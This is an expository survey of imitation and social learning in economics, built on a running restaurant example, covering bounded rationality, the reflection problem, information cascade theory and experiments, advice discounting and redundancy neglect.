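# Imitation and bounded rationality in human choice

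## Individual optimisation, bounded rationality and the reasons people act alike

Imitation means choosing an action because one has seen someone else choose it. Farmers plant the variety their neighbours plant, investors buy what other investors have bought, and visitors to an unfamiliar town choose restaurants that are already busy. Imitation is part of social learning, the wider term for changing one's beliefs or behaviour after observing other people's choices or results. Economists have studied it closely for about thirty years. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), reports that watching others can pool scattered information efficiently, but can also lead to inaccurate decisions and to mass behaviour that breaks down easily.

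The standard economic theory of choice assumes that people work out what is best for themselves. Imitation is easiest to understand by comparison with that benchmark. The running example is a visitor who must choose between two restaurants, the Anchor and the Bell.

### Working out the best choice

Suppose a good meal is worth 10 to the visitor and a poor one 2. She thinks the Anchor serves a good meal with probability 0.6 and the Bell with probability 0.5. The expected payoff of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 for the Anchor and 6 for the Bell, so an optimiser goes to the Anchor.

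Often the payoff also depends on what other people do. Suppose the visitor has a friend coming to dinner, the two cannot reach each other, and eating together adds 5 to the value of the meal for both. If the friend is at the Bell, joining him gives the visitor 11 and eating alone at the Anchor gives her 6.8. The Bell is now her best response, the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the others do. A set of choices in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else is a Nash equilibrium (Nash 1950, *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*). If the friend values the two kitchens as she does, this game has two equilibria in which each player simply picks a restaurant. In one, both eat at the Anchor and get 11.8 each. In the other, both eat at the Bell and get 11 each. Both would prefer to be at the Anchor together, but neither would switch from the Bell on their own.

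Optimisation can also lead people to act differently from one another. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, counts restaurant dining as a case of congestion, where each additional customer makes the others wait longer. If the queue at a restaurant is long enough, the best response is to eat somewhere less crowded.

### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) sets out what a person must do to optimise fully. The chooser must know what could follow from each option, attach a payoff to every outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently and, unless the outcomes are certain, assign them probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with a chooser of limited knowledge and ability. In this view, which economists call bounded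 rationality, people use simpler procedures than full optimisation because they have limited information, time and capacity to calculate.

Satisficing is the procedure most closely associated with Simon. The chooser divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines options one after another, and takes the first that is satisfactory. In Simon's example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches that price. Psychologists call such a threshold an aspiration level. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller who has asked too much eventually lowers the price he will accept.

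Simon also calculated how the same seller would optimise fully. Each day's acceptance price should equal the expected sale price if the house stays unsold that day and the seller sets every later price optimally. To calculate it, he needs the probability distribution of offers for every future day. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price and adjusts it as he sees the offers. Looking for a good enough option reduces the calculation far more in chess. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves from a middle-game position allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. By searching for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two positions he tried.

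Simon presented these as hypotheses. He based them on common experience and what he called "casual empiricism", and he did not specify when people use each simplification.

### Copying as a shortcut and as an inference

Copying suits a boundedly rational chooser. Simon distinguished the options open to a person from the smaller set that the person considers, and copying other people is an easy way to arrive at the smaller set. The visitor who looks through two windows, sees contented diners at the Bell and walks in has not estimated any probabilities or read a menu. She may have missed a better meal, but if the Anchor is better by 0.8 and finding that out would have taken half an hour that she values at 1, copying has left her 0.2 ahead.

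John Conlisk modelled this trade-off in 1980. According to *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), his optimisers incur a cost to decide, his imitators avoid that cost but decide less well because they observe others with a delay, and the two types coexist. *Behavioural Heterogeneity under Evolutionary Pressure* (Sethi and Franke, 1995) examines a related contest between agents who optimise at a cost and agents who form expectations by a free rule of thumb. Low optimisation costs favour the optimisers. The free rule is not imitation, but the comparison is again between the cost of optimising and the benefit of deciding better.

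People who copy others have not necessarily calculated that copying is worthwhile. Simon insisted that people generally do not know how much effort it would take to find better options, so they cannot work out how much thinking is optimal. A shortcut can still benefit its users on average, even if they do not know that it does.

Copying can also result from correct reasoning. Suppose a visitor has no view about which of two restaurants, the Anchor or the Bell, is better. She then receives a private signal, meaning evidence that only she sees: a tip in favour of the Anchor from a source that is right 60% of the time. Next she watches a local resident walk into the Bell. She knows that residents judge on their own separate evidence and pick the better restaurant 80% of the time. The odds in favour of the Bell are therefore (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.6), or 8 to 3, a probability of about 73%, so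 she should follow the resident rather than her tip. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that such reasoning is entirely rational for people who care nothing about conformity. When many people reason this way in turn, they may enter an information cascade, in which everyone rationally follows earlier choices regardless of their own signals.

### Four reasons for acting alike

In both cases, an onlooker sees a woman walk into the Bell after someone else has. Researchers sort the possible causes in several ways. Bikhchandani and colleagues list penalties for deviants, payoffs that rise when others make the same choice, a preference for conformity, and communication. Manski sorts causes by whether other people's actions change a person's constraints, expectations or preferences. Four reasons matter most for the study of imitation.

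People may copy others' choices because those choices carry information. They may also benefit from matching itself, as when they drive on the right because other drivers do. Economists use the term strategic complementarities for cases where one person's gain from doing more of something rises as others do more of it. *Information and Learning in Markets* (2011) notes that people in such games tend to act alike. Penalties for deviating belong in this category too, since they give people a reason to match. People may also simply like to do what others do, which is conformity in the strict sense. Finally, copying may be a habit or shortcut, applied without much thought about what the other person knows.

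People who act alike for different reasons can respond differently when circumstances change. A diner who followed the crowd to the Bell because they seemed to know which restaurant was good no longer has a reason to follow them after learning that they all chose by tossing a coin. But a driver who learns that the other drivers settled on the right-hand side by coin toss has just as much reason to keep right as before.

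New information can similarly distinguish conformity from learning. If a reliable critic who has tried both restaurants prefers the Anchor, a diner who was inferring quality from full tables should switch to it, while one who likes being among the majority may well stay. Manski argues more generally that new information can change or end imitation based on expectations but should not affect imitation based on preferences. His example is the American crack cocaine epidemic, for which he offers a plausible but unproven explanation based on learning. Young people in the 1980s may have seen their peers take up the drug and apparently enjoy it, whereas those in the 1990s could see what it had done to addicts. If that explanation is right, a warning campaign might have worked early on but been unnecessary later. If the drug instead spread because wider use reduced the stigma, warnings would have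 had much less effect.

### The reflection problem

Even with a lot of data on real behaviour, researchers usually cannot show that anyone is imitating, let alone determine why people act alike.

People who work in the same office may tend to eat at the same restaurant because they imitate each other, because they share surroundings (the restaurant is next door), or because they are similar (the office pays them all enough to eat somewhere expensive). Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the researcher to someone watching a person and a mirror image move together. The image might cause the person's movements or reflect them, or both might respond to something else. An observer who knows nothing about optics or human behaviour cannot tell which by watching longer. Manski calls this the reflection problem.

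It persists even when the researcher knows who works where and has ruled out hidden common causes. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed this with a linear model, which in simplified form runs as follows. Let *y* be the number of lunches a worker eats at the Bell each month, *m* the office average of *y*, and *z* the worker's income in suitable units. Leaving chance variation aside,

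*y* = β*m* + γ*z*,

where β, a number below 1, measures how strongly workers respond to their colleagues' behaviour. Averaging over the office gives *m* = β*m* + γ*z̄*, with *z̄* the average income, and therefore *m* = γ*z̄* / (1 − β). Putting this back into the first equation yields

*y* = γ*z* + [βγ / (1 − β)] *z̄*.

The equation now includes colleagues' income but not their behaviour. It would also describe an office where workers are affected by how well paid their colleagues are, but not by what they eat. Social scientists call the effect of colleagues' pay a contextual effect. With γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the imitating office produces exactly the same data as a non-imitating office with a contextual effect of 1.

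The two offices would still react differently to a change. Suppose a voucher leads each worker to eat one more lunch a month at the Bell, before any influence from colleagues. The average rises by one lunch in the non-imitating office but by two in the imitating office, because workers there also respond to each other's extra lunches.

The problem is worse if the researcher has to guess the reference group, the people whose actions and payoffs a person can observe and compare with their own. If the researcher groups diners by street, age or surname, a regression of individual behaviour on the group's average behaviour will have a slope of one, because the average is calculated from those same individuals. Manski notes that these data therefore cannot refute a conjecture of imitation within any such group.

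Getting around the reflection problem requires outside knowledge. A researcher may assume that people respond to last year's average, to the median, or in some particular nonlinear way, but the conclusion is then only as credible as the assumption. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the problem belongs to a special case and disappears once people care about several reference groups at once. This qualifies Manski's result, though applying it still requires knowing which groups those are. Even convincing evidence that colleagues influence each other would not show whether they were learning, matching, conforming or following a habit.

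### What experiments can and cannot settle

Manski concluded that much of the missing evidence would have to come from experiments and from people's own statements about why they act. In an incentivised experiment, participants earn money according to their choices. Because the experimenter sets the payments, the best choice is usually known, and participants who depart from it earn less. Random assignment to groups prevents similar people from seeking each other out. The experimenter also controls what participants learn about each other, and so can remove reasons for copying one at a time. For example, participants gain nothing by matching others if they are paid only for their own correct answers. If they are also shown choices made by people who knew nothing, they have nothing to learn from copying, so any copying that remains must have another explanation.

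*Over-confidence and Low-cost Heuristics* (Cicognani and Mittone, 2014) reports an experiment on whether people copy others to save mental effort. Participants had ten minutes to find, among 16 covered cards, the abstract figure most like a target, and earned between 0.25 and 4 euros depending on the card they chose. They could also take an extra card without inspecting it. Some participants learned only that this card was among the best eight. Others also learned that most people in an earlier session had chosen it, so any difference between the groups must come from this information. To vary the effort required, the experimenters drew the figures with either 100 or 400 black squares. If people copy to save effort, knowing the majority's choice should increase use of the extra card most in the harder version. Cicognani and Mittone found no strong evidence of imitation overall. However, participants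 tended to believe that the majority had chosen well when the task was hard, and those who took the extra card were markedly under-confident about their own skill.

*Observational Learning* (Cai, Chen and Fang, 2009) reports a randomised experiment outside the laboratory, at a Beijing restaurant chain whose menu had about 60 items. According to Duke Today (2009), the researchers recorded orders for a week in October 2006 before putting placards on randomly chosen tables. Telling customers which five dishes were the most popular raised demand for those dishes by 13 to 20%. The researchers also tested whether placards increased demand merely by drawing attention to dishes, and found no significant effect. There was modest evidence that infrequent customers responded more. In a later field experiment, reported in *The influence of food recommendations* (Bookwala, Gallemore and Gómez-Miñambres,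 2022), a "most popular" label increased demand only among people from outside the region.

Both patterns fit learning better than conformity, because a regular has less to learn from a popularity ranking but no obvious reason to care less about fitting in. The inference is not conclusive, since the researchers randomised the recommendations but not who was a regular or a local, and newcomers may differ from regulars in other ways.

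Experiments also have limits. Manski points out that experimenters can manipulate only some interactions, often in rather artificial settings, and that they typically form the groups for the occasion, which makes it hard to extend the results to families, villages or firms. Recruiting participants at random from the population would not solve this, because the study is of groups, not individuals. Laboratory sessions are also short, and the sums at stake are small compared with a farmer's harvest. Outside the laboratory people choose whom to watch, and randomly assigning them people to watch removes that choice from the study.

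## Inferring what others know from what they chose

Learning from other people's choices has a more exact theory than any other reason people act alike. The theory dates from 1992, when Abhijit Banerjee, in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch separately worked out what happens when people choose in sequence and each sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Banerjee called the result herding, and the others called it an information cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues say the terms mean essentially the same thing, although the two models differ in several ways. The simplest version has two options and two possible signals.

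### The sequential model

Suppose that one of two restaurants, the Anchor or the Bell, is better, and that each is equally likely to be the better one before anyone has any evidence. Diners arrive one at a time and care only about eating at the better restaurant. Each has a private signal, a tip that names the better restaurant with probability *q* = 2/3, and errors in the tips are independent across diners. Each diner also sees where all the earlier diners went.

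Under Bayes' rule, a diner updates her odds that the Anchor is better than the Bell by multiplying her prior odds by the probability of the new evidence if the Anchor is better, divided by its probability if the Bell is better. A tip for the Anchor has probability 2/3 if the Anchor is better and 1/3 if the Bell is, so it doubles her odds on the Anchor, while a tip for the Bell halves them.

The first diner has only her tip to go on, so she follows it, and everyone behind her can tell what it was. Say she goes to the Anchor. If the second diner's tip also favours the Anchor, his odds in its favour are 2 × 2, or 4 to 1, and he joins her. If his tip favours the Bell, the two tips cancel and he is indifferent. We assume for now that indifferent diners follow their own tips, so his choice also reveals his tip.

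The third diner finds the first two at the Anchor and has a tip for the Bell. Her odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of the Anchor, so her best choice is to ignore her tip. She would have gone to the Anchor with the opposite tip too, so others learn nothing from her choice. Every later diner is in the same position and reasons the same way, which makes this an information cascade. However many more diners join, the crowd reflects only two tips, and a passer-by should still infer odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the Anchor.

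If the first two diners split, their tips cancel and the third starts afresh. A pair splits with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 4/9, so the chance that no cascade has begun after six diners is (4/9)³, or about 9%. Both members of a pair have correct tips with probability *q*² = 4/9 and wrong ones with probability (1 − *q*)² = 1/9. Because a split only restarts the process, the probability that the cascade ends up at the worse restaurant is

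(1 − *q*)² / [*q*² + (1 − *q*)²] = (1/9) / (5/9) = 1/5.

One cascade in five is wrong even though nobody has reasoned badly. Diners in a cascade are still right more often than they would be alone, 80% of the time instead of 67%. But the group holds far more evidence than it uses, because each diner who joins the cascade makes the best choice for herself without revealing her own tip to those behind her. If 21 diners could see each other's tips and followed the majority, they would be right about 94% of the time, and with a large enough group that figure would get arbitrarily close to 100%.

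The figure of one in five depends on what indifferent diners do. If they toss a coin, as Bikhchandani and colleagues assume, the second diner's choice is weaker evidence. When the third diner's own tip disagrees with the crowd, the odds that the crowd is right are only 5 to 4, and two cascades in seven are wrong. If indifferent diners always copy, the first diner's tip decides everyone's choice, and one cascade in three is wrong.

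Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. Suppose fifty diners have gone to the Anchor and a newspaper then prints a tip, no better than any diner's, in favour of the Bell. The public odds in favour of the Anchor fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next diner with a tip for the Bell is now indifferent and follows it, so choices again reveal something about diners' tips. Even without the newspaper's tip, a newcomer whose signal is right more than 80% of the time would follow it against the crowd. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why surgical fads and quack treatments rise and fall among doctors who rely on what their colleagues are doing.

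Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues point out in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that choices alone can hardly refute the theory. Suppose three diners in a row choose the Anchor and a fourth chooses the Bell. The fourth choice can be rational, even though it looks like a mistake. If the second and third diners would have copied the first whenever they were indifferent, their choices revealed nothing about their own tips, so a fourth diner with a tip for the Bell could reasonably follow it. Any sequence of choices fits some equilibrium for some set of signals. Testing the theory therefore requires knowing the signals, which in practice means an experiment in which the researcher assigns them.

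### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the model into a guessing game with two urns. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and each participant privately saw one ball from it, a signal that was right two times in three. Six participants then announced in turn which urn they thought it was, and the experimenters paid those who guessed correctly. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses favoured one urn.

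Goeree and colleagues report that among 45 of these six-person sequences, 64% had a cascade that lasted to the end and 27% had one that broke. Participants went against the cascade nearly 5% of the time when their own ball agreed with it and more than 25% of the time when their ball disagreed.

The high rate of agreement supports the theory less than it seems to. A participant who always follows her own ball makes the same choices as a perfect reasoner unless she goes third or later and her ball conflicts with the crowd, so only those cases can distinguish the two. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested experimentally whether people join cascades for the right reasons. They found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained the data much better than Bayes' rule did.

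Six choices are also too few to show whether a cascade lasts. Goeree and colleagues therefore ran sequences of 20 and 40 people at Caltech and UCLA, with signals that were right either five or six times in nine. A correct guess earned $1.00 and a wrong one $0.10. In theory, each sequence should contain a single cascade that begins early and never ends.

| Signal right | People in sequence | Sequences | Sequences with one unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades | Average length of a cascade |
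|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.47 | 2.43 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.54 | 2.00 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 2.99 | 3.27 |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.73 | 7.83 |

Only 25 of the 322 sequences matched the theory. In the others, cascades formed, collapsed after a few choices and formed again. Cascades were less likely to collapse when signals were more accurate. In one extra session, where signals were right three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences of 20 people had a single unbroken cascade.

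In 84% of cases the person who broke a cascade held a signal against it, so later participants could learn from the break. Most broken cascades re-formed on the same urn, whether it was the right one or not. But when a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21% of the time, whereas when a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time. Later cascades were correct more often than earlier ones.

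### Noisy choice

To explain these patterns, Goeree and colleagues use quantal response equilibrium, a variant of Nash equilibrium in which people make mistakes but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the usual "logit" form, a diner who has weighed all her evidence and thinks that the Anchor is better with probability π goes there with probability

P(Anchor) = 1 / (1 + exp[λ(1 − 2π)]).

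λ measures how strongly she responds to the difference in expected payoff. When λ = 0, she chooses at random, and as λ grows without limit, the probability that she picks the restaurant she thinks is better approaches 1. These choices form an equilibrium because everyone also knows how error-prone the others are and gives their choices the right amount of weight.

Goeree and colleagues estimate λ at 6.12 from their pooled data. If we ignore the small discount the third diner would apply to the first two choices, a tip for the Bell leaves her 2/3 sure of the Anchor, and the formula predicts that she breaks the cascade about 12% of the time. With a tip for the Anchor, she is 8/9 sure and breaks it less than 1% of the time. A break is therefore strong evidence of a contrary tip. Because people in this model sometimes make mistakes that leave them slightly worse off, every choice reveals something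 about the chooser's signal, and in a long enough sequence the public belief converges on the truth.

Noise alone does not fit the data, because it would split indifferent participants evenly, and 85% of them followed their own signal. Goeree and colleagues therefore let people in their model count their own signal as α signals. A correct reasoner has α = 1, and the estimate is 2.46. Adding α raised the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by 184 points. It rose by only 14 when the model allowed participants to misjudge how error-prone the others were.

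With an α of that size, the third diner's contrary tip counts for odds of 2 to the power 2.46, or about 5.5 to 1, which outweighs the 4 to 1 implied by the two people she can see at the Anchor. She therefore goes to the Bell, and a cascade takes a longer run of matching choices to start than the theory predicts.

### Whether people copy enough

If people overweight their own signals, they should also lose money by copying too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, measured this with data from 13 cascade experiments. He grouped decisions in which people in the same treatment had seen the same earlier choices and held the same signal, then counted how often that signal was wrong. He could then tell whether it paid to contradict the signal given how the other participants actually behaved, mistakes included, without relying on a theory of how they should have behaved.

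People with correct expectations should contradict their signal once it is more likely wrong than right. Weizsäcker found that the average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded about 2 to 1. Half of participants contradicted their signal when it was wrong with probability 0.68. The third diner in the worked example faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so the average participant would be close to undecided at the point where cascades should begin in theory.

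Weizsäcker reports that when following others was profitable, participants earned 53% of the possible payoff, only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random. They did better when all their predecessors agreed. Early participants in such sequences mostly stuck to their own signals, but Weizsäcker's supplementary analysis found that later ones came relatively close to the correct response.

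*Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's article by Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), repeated the analysis on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. About 95% of the data were the same in both analyses. The comment confirmed the bias but found it smaller. The crossing point moved from 0.68 to 0.61, which lowers the odds that people demand from about 2.1:1 to about 1.6:1. When contradicting their own signal paid more, participants did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis.

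The two estimates differ because they treat luck differently. The experimenters told participants the true quality of their signals, but Weizsäcker's count reflects how often the signals happened to be right in the data. Suppose a person who has seen nobody else choose holds a signal that is right two times in three, and this situation occurs three times. There is a 26% chance that the signal is wrong at least twice. By Weizsäcker's count, following the signal would then be an error, even though it was the sensible choice. In four treatments that both datasets contain, the count does imply that the first person to choose should have gone against their own signal, which is never good advice.

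Ziegelmeyer and colleagues fixed the quality of the signals at its true value and estimated only how people chose. They also applied Weizsäcker's method to simulated players in a quantal response equilibrium, who by construction have correct expectations about each other. These players, too, seemed reluctant to follow others, with a crossing point of about 0.66 when their choices were very noisy and 0.56 when they were less noisy. The apparent bias vanished when the researchers used the true signal qualities.

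The correction is sound, though luck may not explain the whole difference. Weizsäcker also ran his regressions on only the situations that occurred more than 100 times, where chance matters much less, and the fitted line still reaches one half at about 0.66. Those situations come from the minority of treatments with a lot of data, so they may not be typical. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, however, mention one experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 observations, that showed almost no bias. The size of the bias evidently varies a good deal with the design.

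By the corrected estimate, participants earned 87% of what the best choice would have brought them when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues call this moderately successful. Weizsäcker's 53% is evidently a share of the full prize, since random choice would have earned half of it, so it is not comparable with the 87%. The 87% is also less impressive than it sounds, because if the crowd is right 65% of the time, someone who tosses a coin wins half the time and so earns 77% of the optimum.

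### Why people hold on to their own signals

Noise in people's choices cannot produce this reluctance on its own, because the corrected method would have placed the crossing point at one half if players were merely noisy. But people might reasonably distrust a crowd if they think its members make many mistakes. *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment* (De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at University College London that separates this distrust from overconfidence in one's own evidence. Participants stated their beliefs as numbers, which reveal far more than a choice between two urns.

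In the experiment, a good was worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The first participant saw a coloured ball that indicated the true value 70% of the time, then stated the probability that the value was 100. The second participant saw that answer and stated their own probability, then saw an independent, equally reliable ball and stated their probability again. The payment rule made honest answers the most profitable. De Filippis and colleagues convert each change of belief into a weight, where 1 means the person used the ball as Bayes' rule requires and 2 means they treated it as if it were two balls of the same colour.

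People who had seen only their own ball gave it a median weight of exactly 1. Individuals varied a lot, but people did not generally overrate their private evidence. When participants had seen only their predecessor's number, they gave it a median weight of 0.94, so the typical person hardly discounted it. But a quarter gave it a weight of 0.13 or less. Participants also treated cautious numbers as less reliable, and the median weight fell to 0.48 when the predecessor had stated a belief only slightly above 50.

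This distrust was excessive, because first participants moved in the wrong direction only 3.5% of the time. Someone who knew that would put the probability at 69% after seeing a number above 50, instead of 70%. Quantal response equilibrium correctly predicts that people expect mistakes to be more common when little is at stake, but it also assumes that they know how common mistakes are, which these participants did not.

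The second participant departed most from Bayes' rule after seeing their own ball. They gave it a median weight of 0.96 if it confirmed their first belief and 1.70 if it contradicted that belief. In a control treatment, in which one person saw two balls in succession with nobody else involved, the corresponding weights were 1.30 and 1.00. People therefore overreact to contradiction when it sets their own evidence against another person's judgement, not to contradiction in general.

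De Filippis and colleagues illustrate the mistake with an investor. An adviser rates a project's chance of success at 70%, and the investor, who trusts him but not completely, settles on 65%. She then gets independent evidence that would by itself imply 30%. By Bayes' rule her new odds are (65/35) × (30/70), a probability of about 44%. She can reasonably think less of the adviser after the bad news, but her 65% already allowed for the chance that he was wrong. If she discounts his advice again, she counts the same doubt twice. With a weight of 1.70 on the new evidence, she ends up at about 31%, close to the 30% she would have reached without his advice.

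The researchers tested this account by asking second participants how likely it was that their predecessor had seen a good signal. Someone reasoning correctly from the predecessor's number should barely change this estimate after seeing their own ball, but participants lowered it substantially when their ball disagreed with the number. In older experiments, people chose between two urns. When a person's signal agreed with the crowd, following either led to the same choice, so experimenters couldn't tell how much weight the signal had. People in those experiments may therefore have overweighted their own signals only when the signals conflicted with the crowd.

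Doubt about other people matters most when one's own evidence is weak. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018), seven participants guessed in public, each with a signal that was right 14 times in 21. Others watched these guesses and then guessed in private, with signals that were right 12, 14 or 18 times in 21. Those with the weakest signals were too reluctant to copy. After seeing a single public guess that contradicted their signal, they had 1.75 times as strong an incentive to follow the guess as to follow the signal, yet on average they followed the guess only slightly more often.

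In a follow-up experiment, March and Ziegelmeyer replaced the public guessers with computers that reasoned perfectly, and told participants so. People with weak or medium signals then learned rather well from short runs of contrary guesses. When humans made the guesses again, participants were again reluctant to follow them, because they believed that other people respond only weakly to their own evidence. The bias here comes from a mistaken view of others, not from an inability to use Bayes' rule.

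Participants with the best signals made the opposite error. As in the restaurant example, even a long run of identical guesses contained no more than about two signals' worth of evidence. Two of the public guessers' signals together give odds of 4 to 1, while a signal that is right 18 times in 21 gives odds of 6 to 1, so these participants should always have trusted their own signal. But when the guesses that contradicted it outnumbered those that agreed by four or more, the average participant followed the majority. These participants would have earned more without seeing anyone else's guesses.

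March and Ziegelmeyer trace this excess to poor updating and to a habit of treating each guess as a sign of a matching signal, even when the guesser was probably copying. This error is closely related to redundancy neglect. No single number can describe how much people copy, because the average participant in these experiments copied too little after one or two choices, when the evidence was most informative, and too much after a long run of them. Individuals also differed widely, with roughly a third learning successfully, a third herding too much and a third clinging to their own signals.

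### Discounting advice

Psychologists have found a similar reluctance in tasks that don't require people to interpret a sequence of choices. In a typical advice experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees another person's estimate and may revise the first answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the gap between the two estimates that the participant closes. Someone who first says 100 km, hears 200 km and settles on 130 km has given the advice a weight of 0.3. If the adviser is as good a judge as the participant and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5.

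People usually give advice less weight than their own judgment. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey and colleagues, 2022) put the average weight on advice at about 0.4. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) reviewed five kinds of experimental task, including cascade games. It counted 45 studies in which people made too little use of what others knew or chose, and four in which they made too much. It concluded that no single explanation covers all of these cases.

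An average weight of 0.4 on advice may reduce accuracy only slightly. Suppose both estimates have an error variance of 1. A participant who puts weight *w* on the advice has an error variance of (1 − *w*)² + *w*², which is 1 if she ignores it, 0.5 if she averages the two estimates and 0.52 if *w* is 0.4. A weight of 0.4 therefore gives her 96% of the available improvement. But the loss can be larger if participants differ. If one in five ignores the advice and the rest average, the mean weight is still 0.4, but the mean error variance is 0.6 and the group gets only 80% of the improvement.

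In the London experiment, the second participant favoured their own ball over the other person's view when the two disagreed. Two common explanations for discounting do not account for this. One is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. In this experiment, however, both pieces of evidence were coloured balls of the same quality, so nobody had better reasons than anybody else. The other explanation is that people state their own answer first and then adjust too little from it, but the second participant heard the other person's view before having any evidence of their own.

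## Counting the same information more than once

In a cascade, the choices of fifty diners in a row at the Anchor reveal only about two tips. A newcomer who assumes that each diner acted on a separate tip counts fifty. This is redundancy neglect, the mistake of treating other people's choices as independent evidence when they partly rest on the same information. It is compatible with the undercopying found in the pooled cascade experiments, since a person can give each predecessor too little weight and still count the same evidence many times.

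In the two-restaurant cascade, the mistake does not change where anyone eats. A correct reasoner puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of the Anchor, while someone who counts fifty tips, each doubling the odds, puts them at more than a million billion to one. The difference matters once people reveal how sure they are or can act on their confidence.

### Naive inference

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, model people who assume that every earlier choice reflects only the chooser's private signal. These people understand that others act on their beliefs, but overlook that those beliefs came partly from watching someone else. Eyster and Rabin attribute this naive inference to inattention rather than to a considered belief that other people never observe each other's choices.

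Suppose that diners arrive one at a time and each announces how likely the Anchor is to be the better restaurant. It helps to work with the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. Let *s*₁ be the strength of the first diner's signal on this scale, positive if it favours the Anchor and negative if it favours the Bell, and let *b*₁ be the belief she announces. A rational diner adds her own signal to the last announcement and ignores the earlier ones, which the last one already includes. A naive diner adds her signal to all the announcements:

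*b*₁ = *s*₁

*b*₂ = *s*₂ + *b*₁ = *s*₂ + *s*₁

*b*₃ = *s*₃ + *b*₂ + *b*₁ = *s*₃ + *s*₂ + 2*s*₁

*b*₄ = *s*₄ + *b*₃ + *b*₂ + *b*₁ = *s*₄ + *s*₃ + 2*s*₂ + 4*s*₁

A rational fourth diner would arrive at *s*₄ + *s*₃ + *s*₂ + *s*₁. A naive fourth diner counts the first signal four times, once from the first announcement, once from the second and twice from the third. In general, person *t* gives the signal of an earlier person *k* a weight of 2 to the power *t* − 1 − *k*. The first signal makes up half of the total weight, however long the line grows.

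Suppose the first two diners have tips for the Anchor, the next four have tips for the Bell, and each tip is worth odds of 2 to 1. Together, the six tips favour the Bell by 4 to 1. The naive sixth diner, however, gives them weights of 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, in order. The Anchor's two tips then count as 24 and the Bell's four as 8, which leaves a net 16 tips for the Anchor, or odds of 65,536 to 1. More tips for the Bell do not correct the error. A naive seventh diner who also has a tip for the Bell believes in the Anchor twice as strongly as the sixth, measured on the logarithmic scale.

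In Eyster and Rabin's own model, signals come in every strength, from worthless to almost conclusive. Rational people always end up at the truth, because each announcement reflects everything known so far and no information is lost, as it would be in a cascade. Naive people sometimes become certain of the wrong answer. In the main simulation, the tenth naive person gives the truth a probability of 5% or less in about 11% of runs, compared with 0.2% for rational people. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, found a gap in the proof that naive beliefs always end in certainty, right or wrong, and closed it without changing the conclusion.

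Rational people are rarely this confident when they are wrong. If two options are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule limits the chance of becoming 99% sure of the wrong one to 1 in 99. Ordinary cascades can often settle on the wrong option, but only if the people in them remain fairly unsure. Redundancy neglect can therefore explain widespread, firm belief in a falsehood, which the cascade model cannot.

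Counting the same information more than once can also leave people worse off for having watched others. Suppose a person's loss is the square of the gap between the probability they announce and the truth, which is 0 or 1. Someone who always says 50% loses 0.25. Naive people in the simulation eventually become certain of the wrong answer, and so lose 1, about one time in nine. Their average loss is 0.11, which is still better than always saying 50%. But if the loss is the fourth power of the gap, which reduces the penalty for moderate errors relative to large ones, saying 50% loses only 0.06 and the naive people still lose 0.11. Having plenty of their own evidence doesn't protect people either. Three people who take turns indefinitely, with a new signal each time, could each discover the truth by ignoring the other two, but if they are naive, all three may become certain of the wrong answer.

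People need not be completely naive to make such errors. Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, prove that a group can end up certain of the wrong answer if, for example, everyone treats the last ten people as two independent signals instead of one, and nobody corrects for it. But if each person in a line sees only the one directly in front, naive people behave exactly like rational ones, since they see no earlier announcements to count again.

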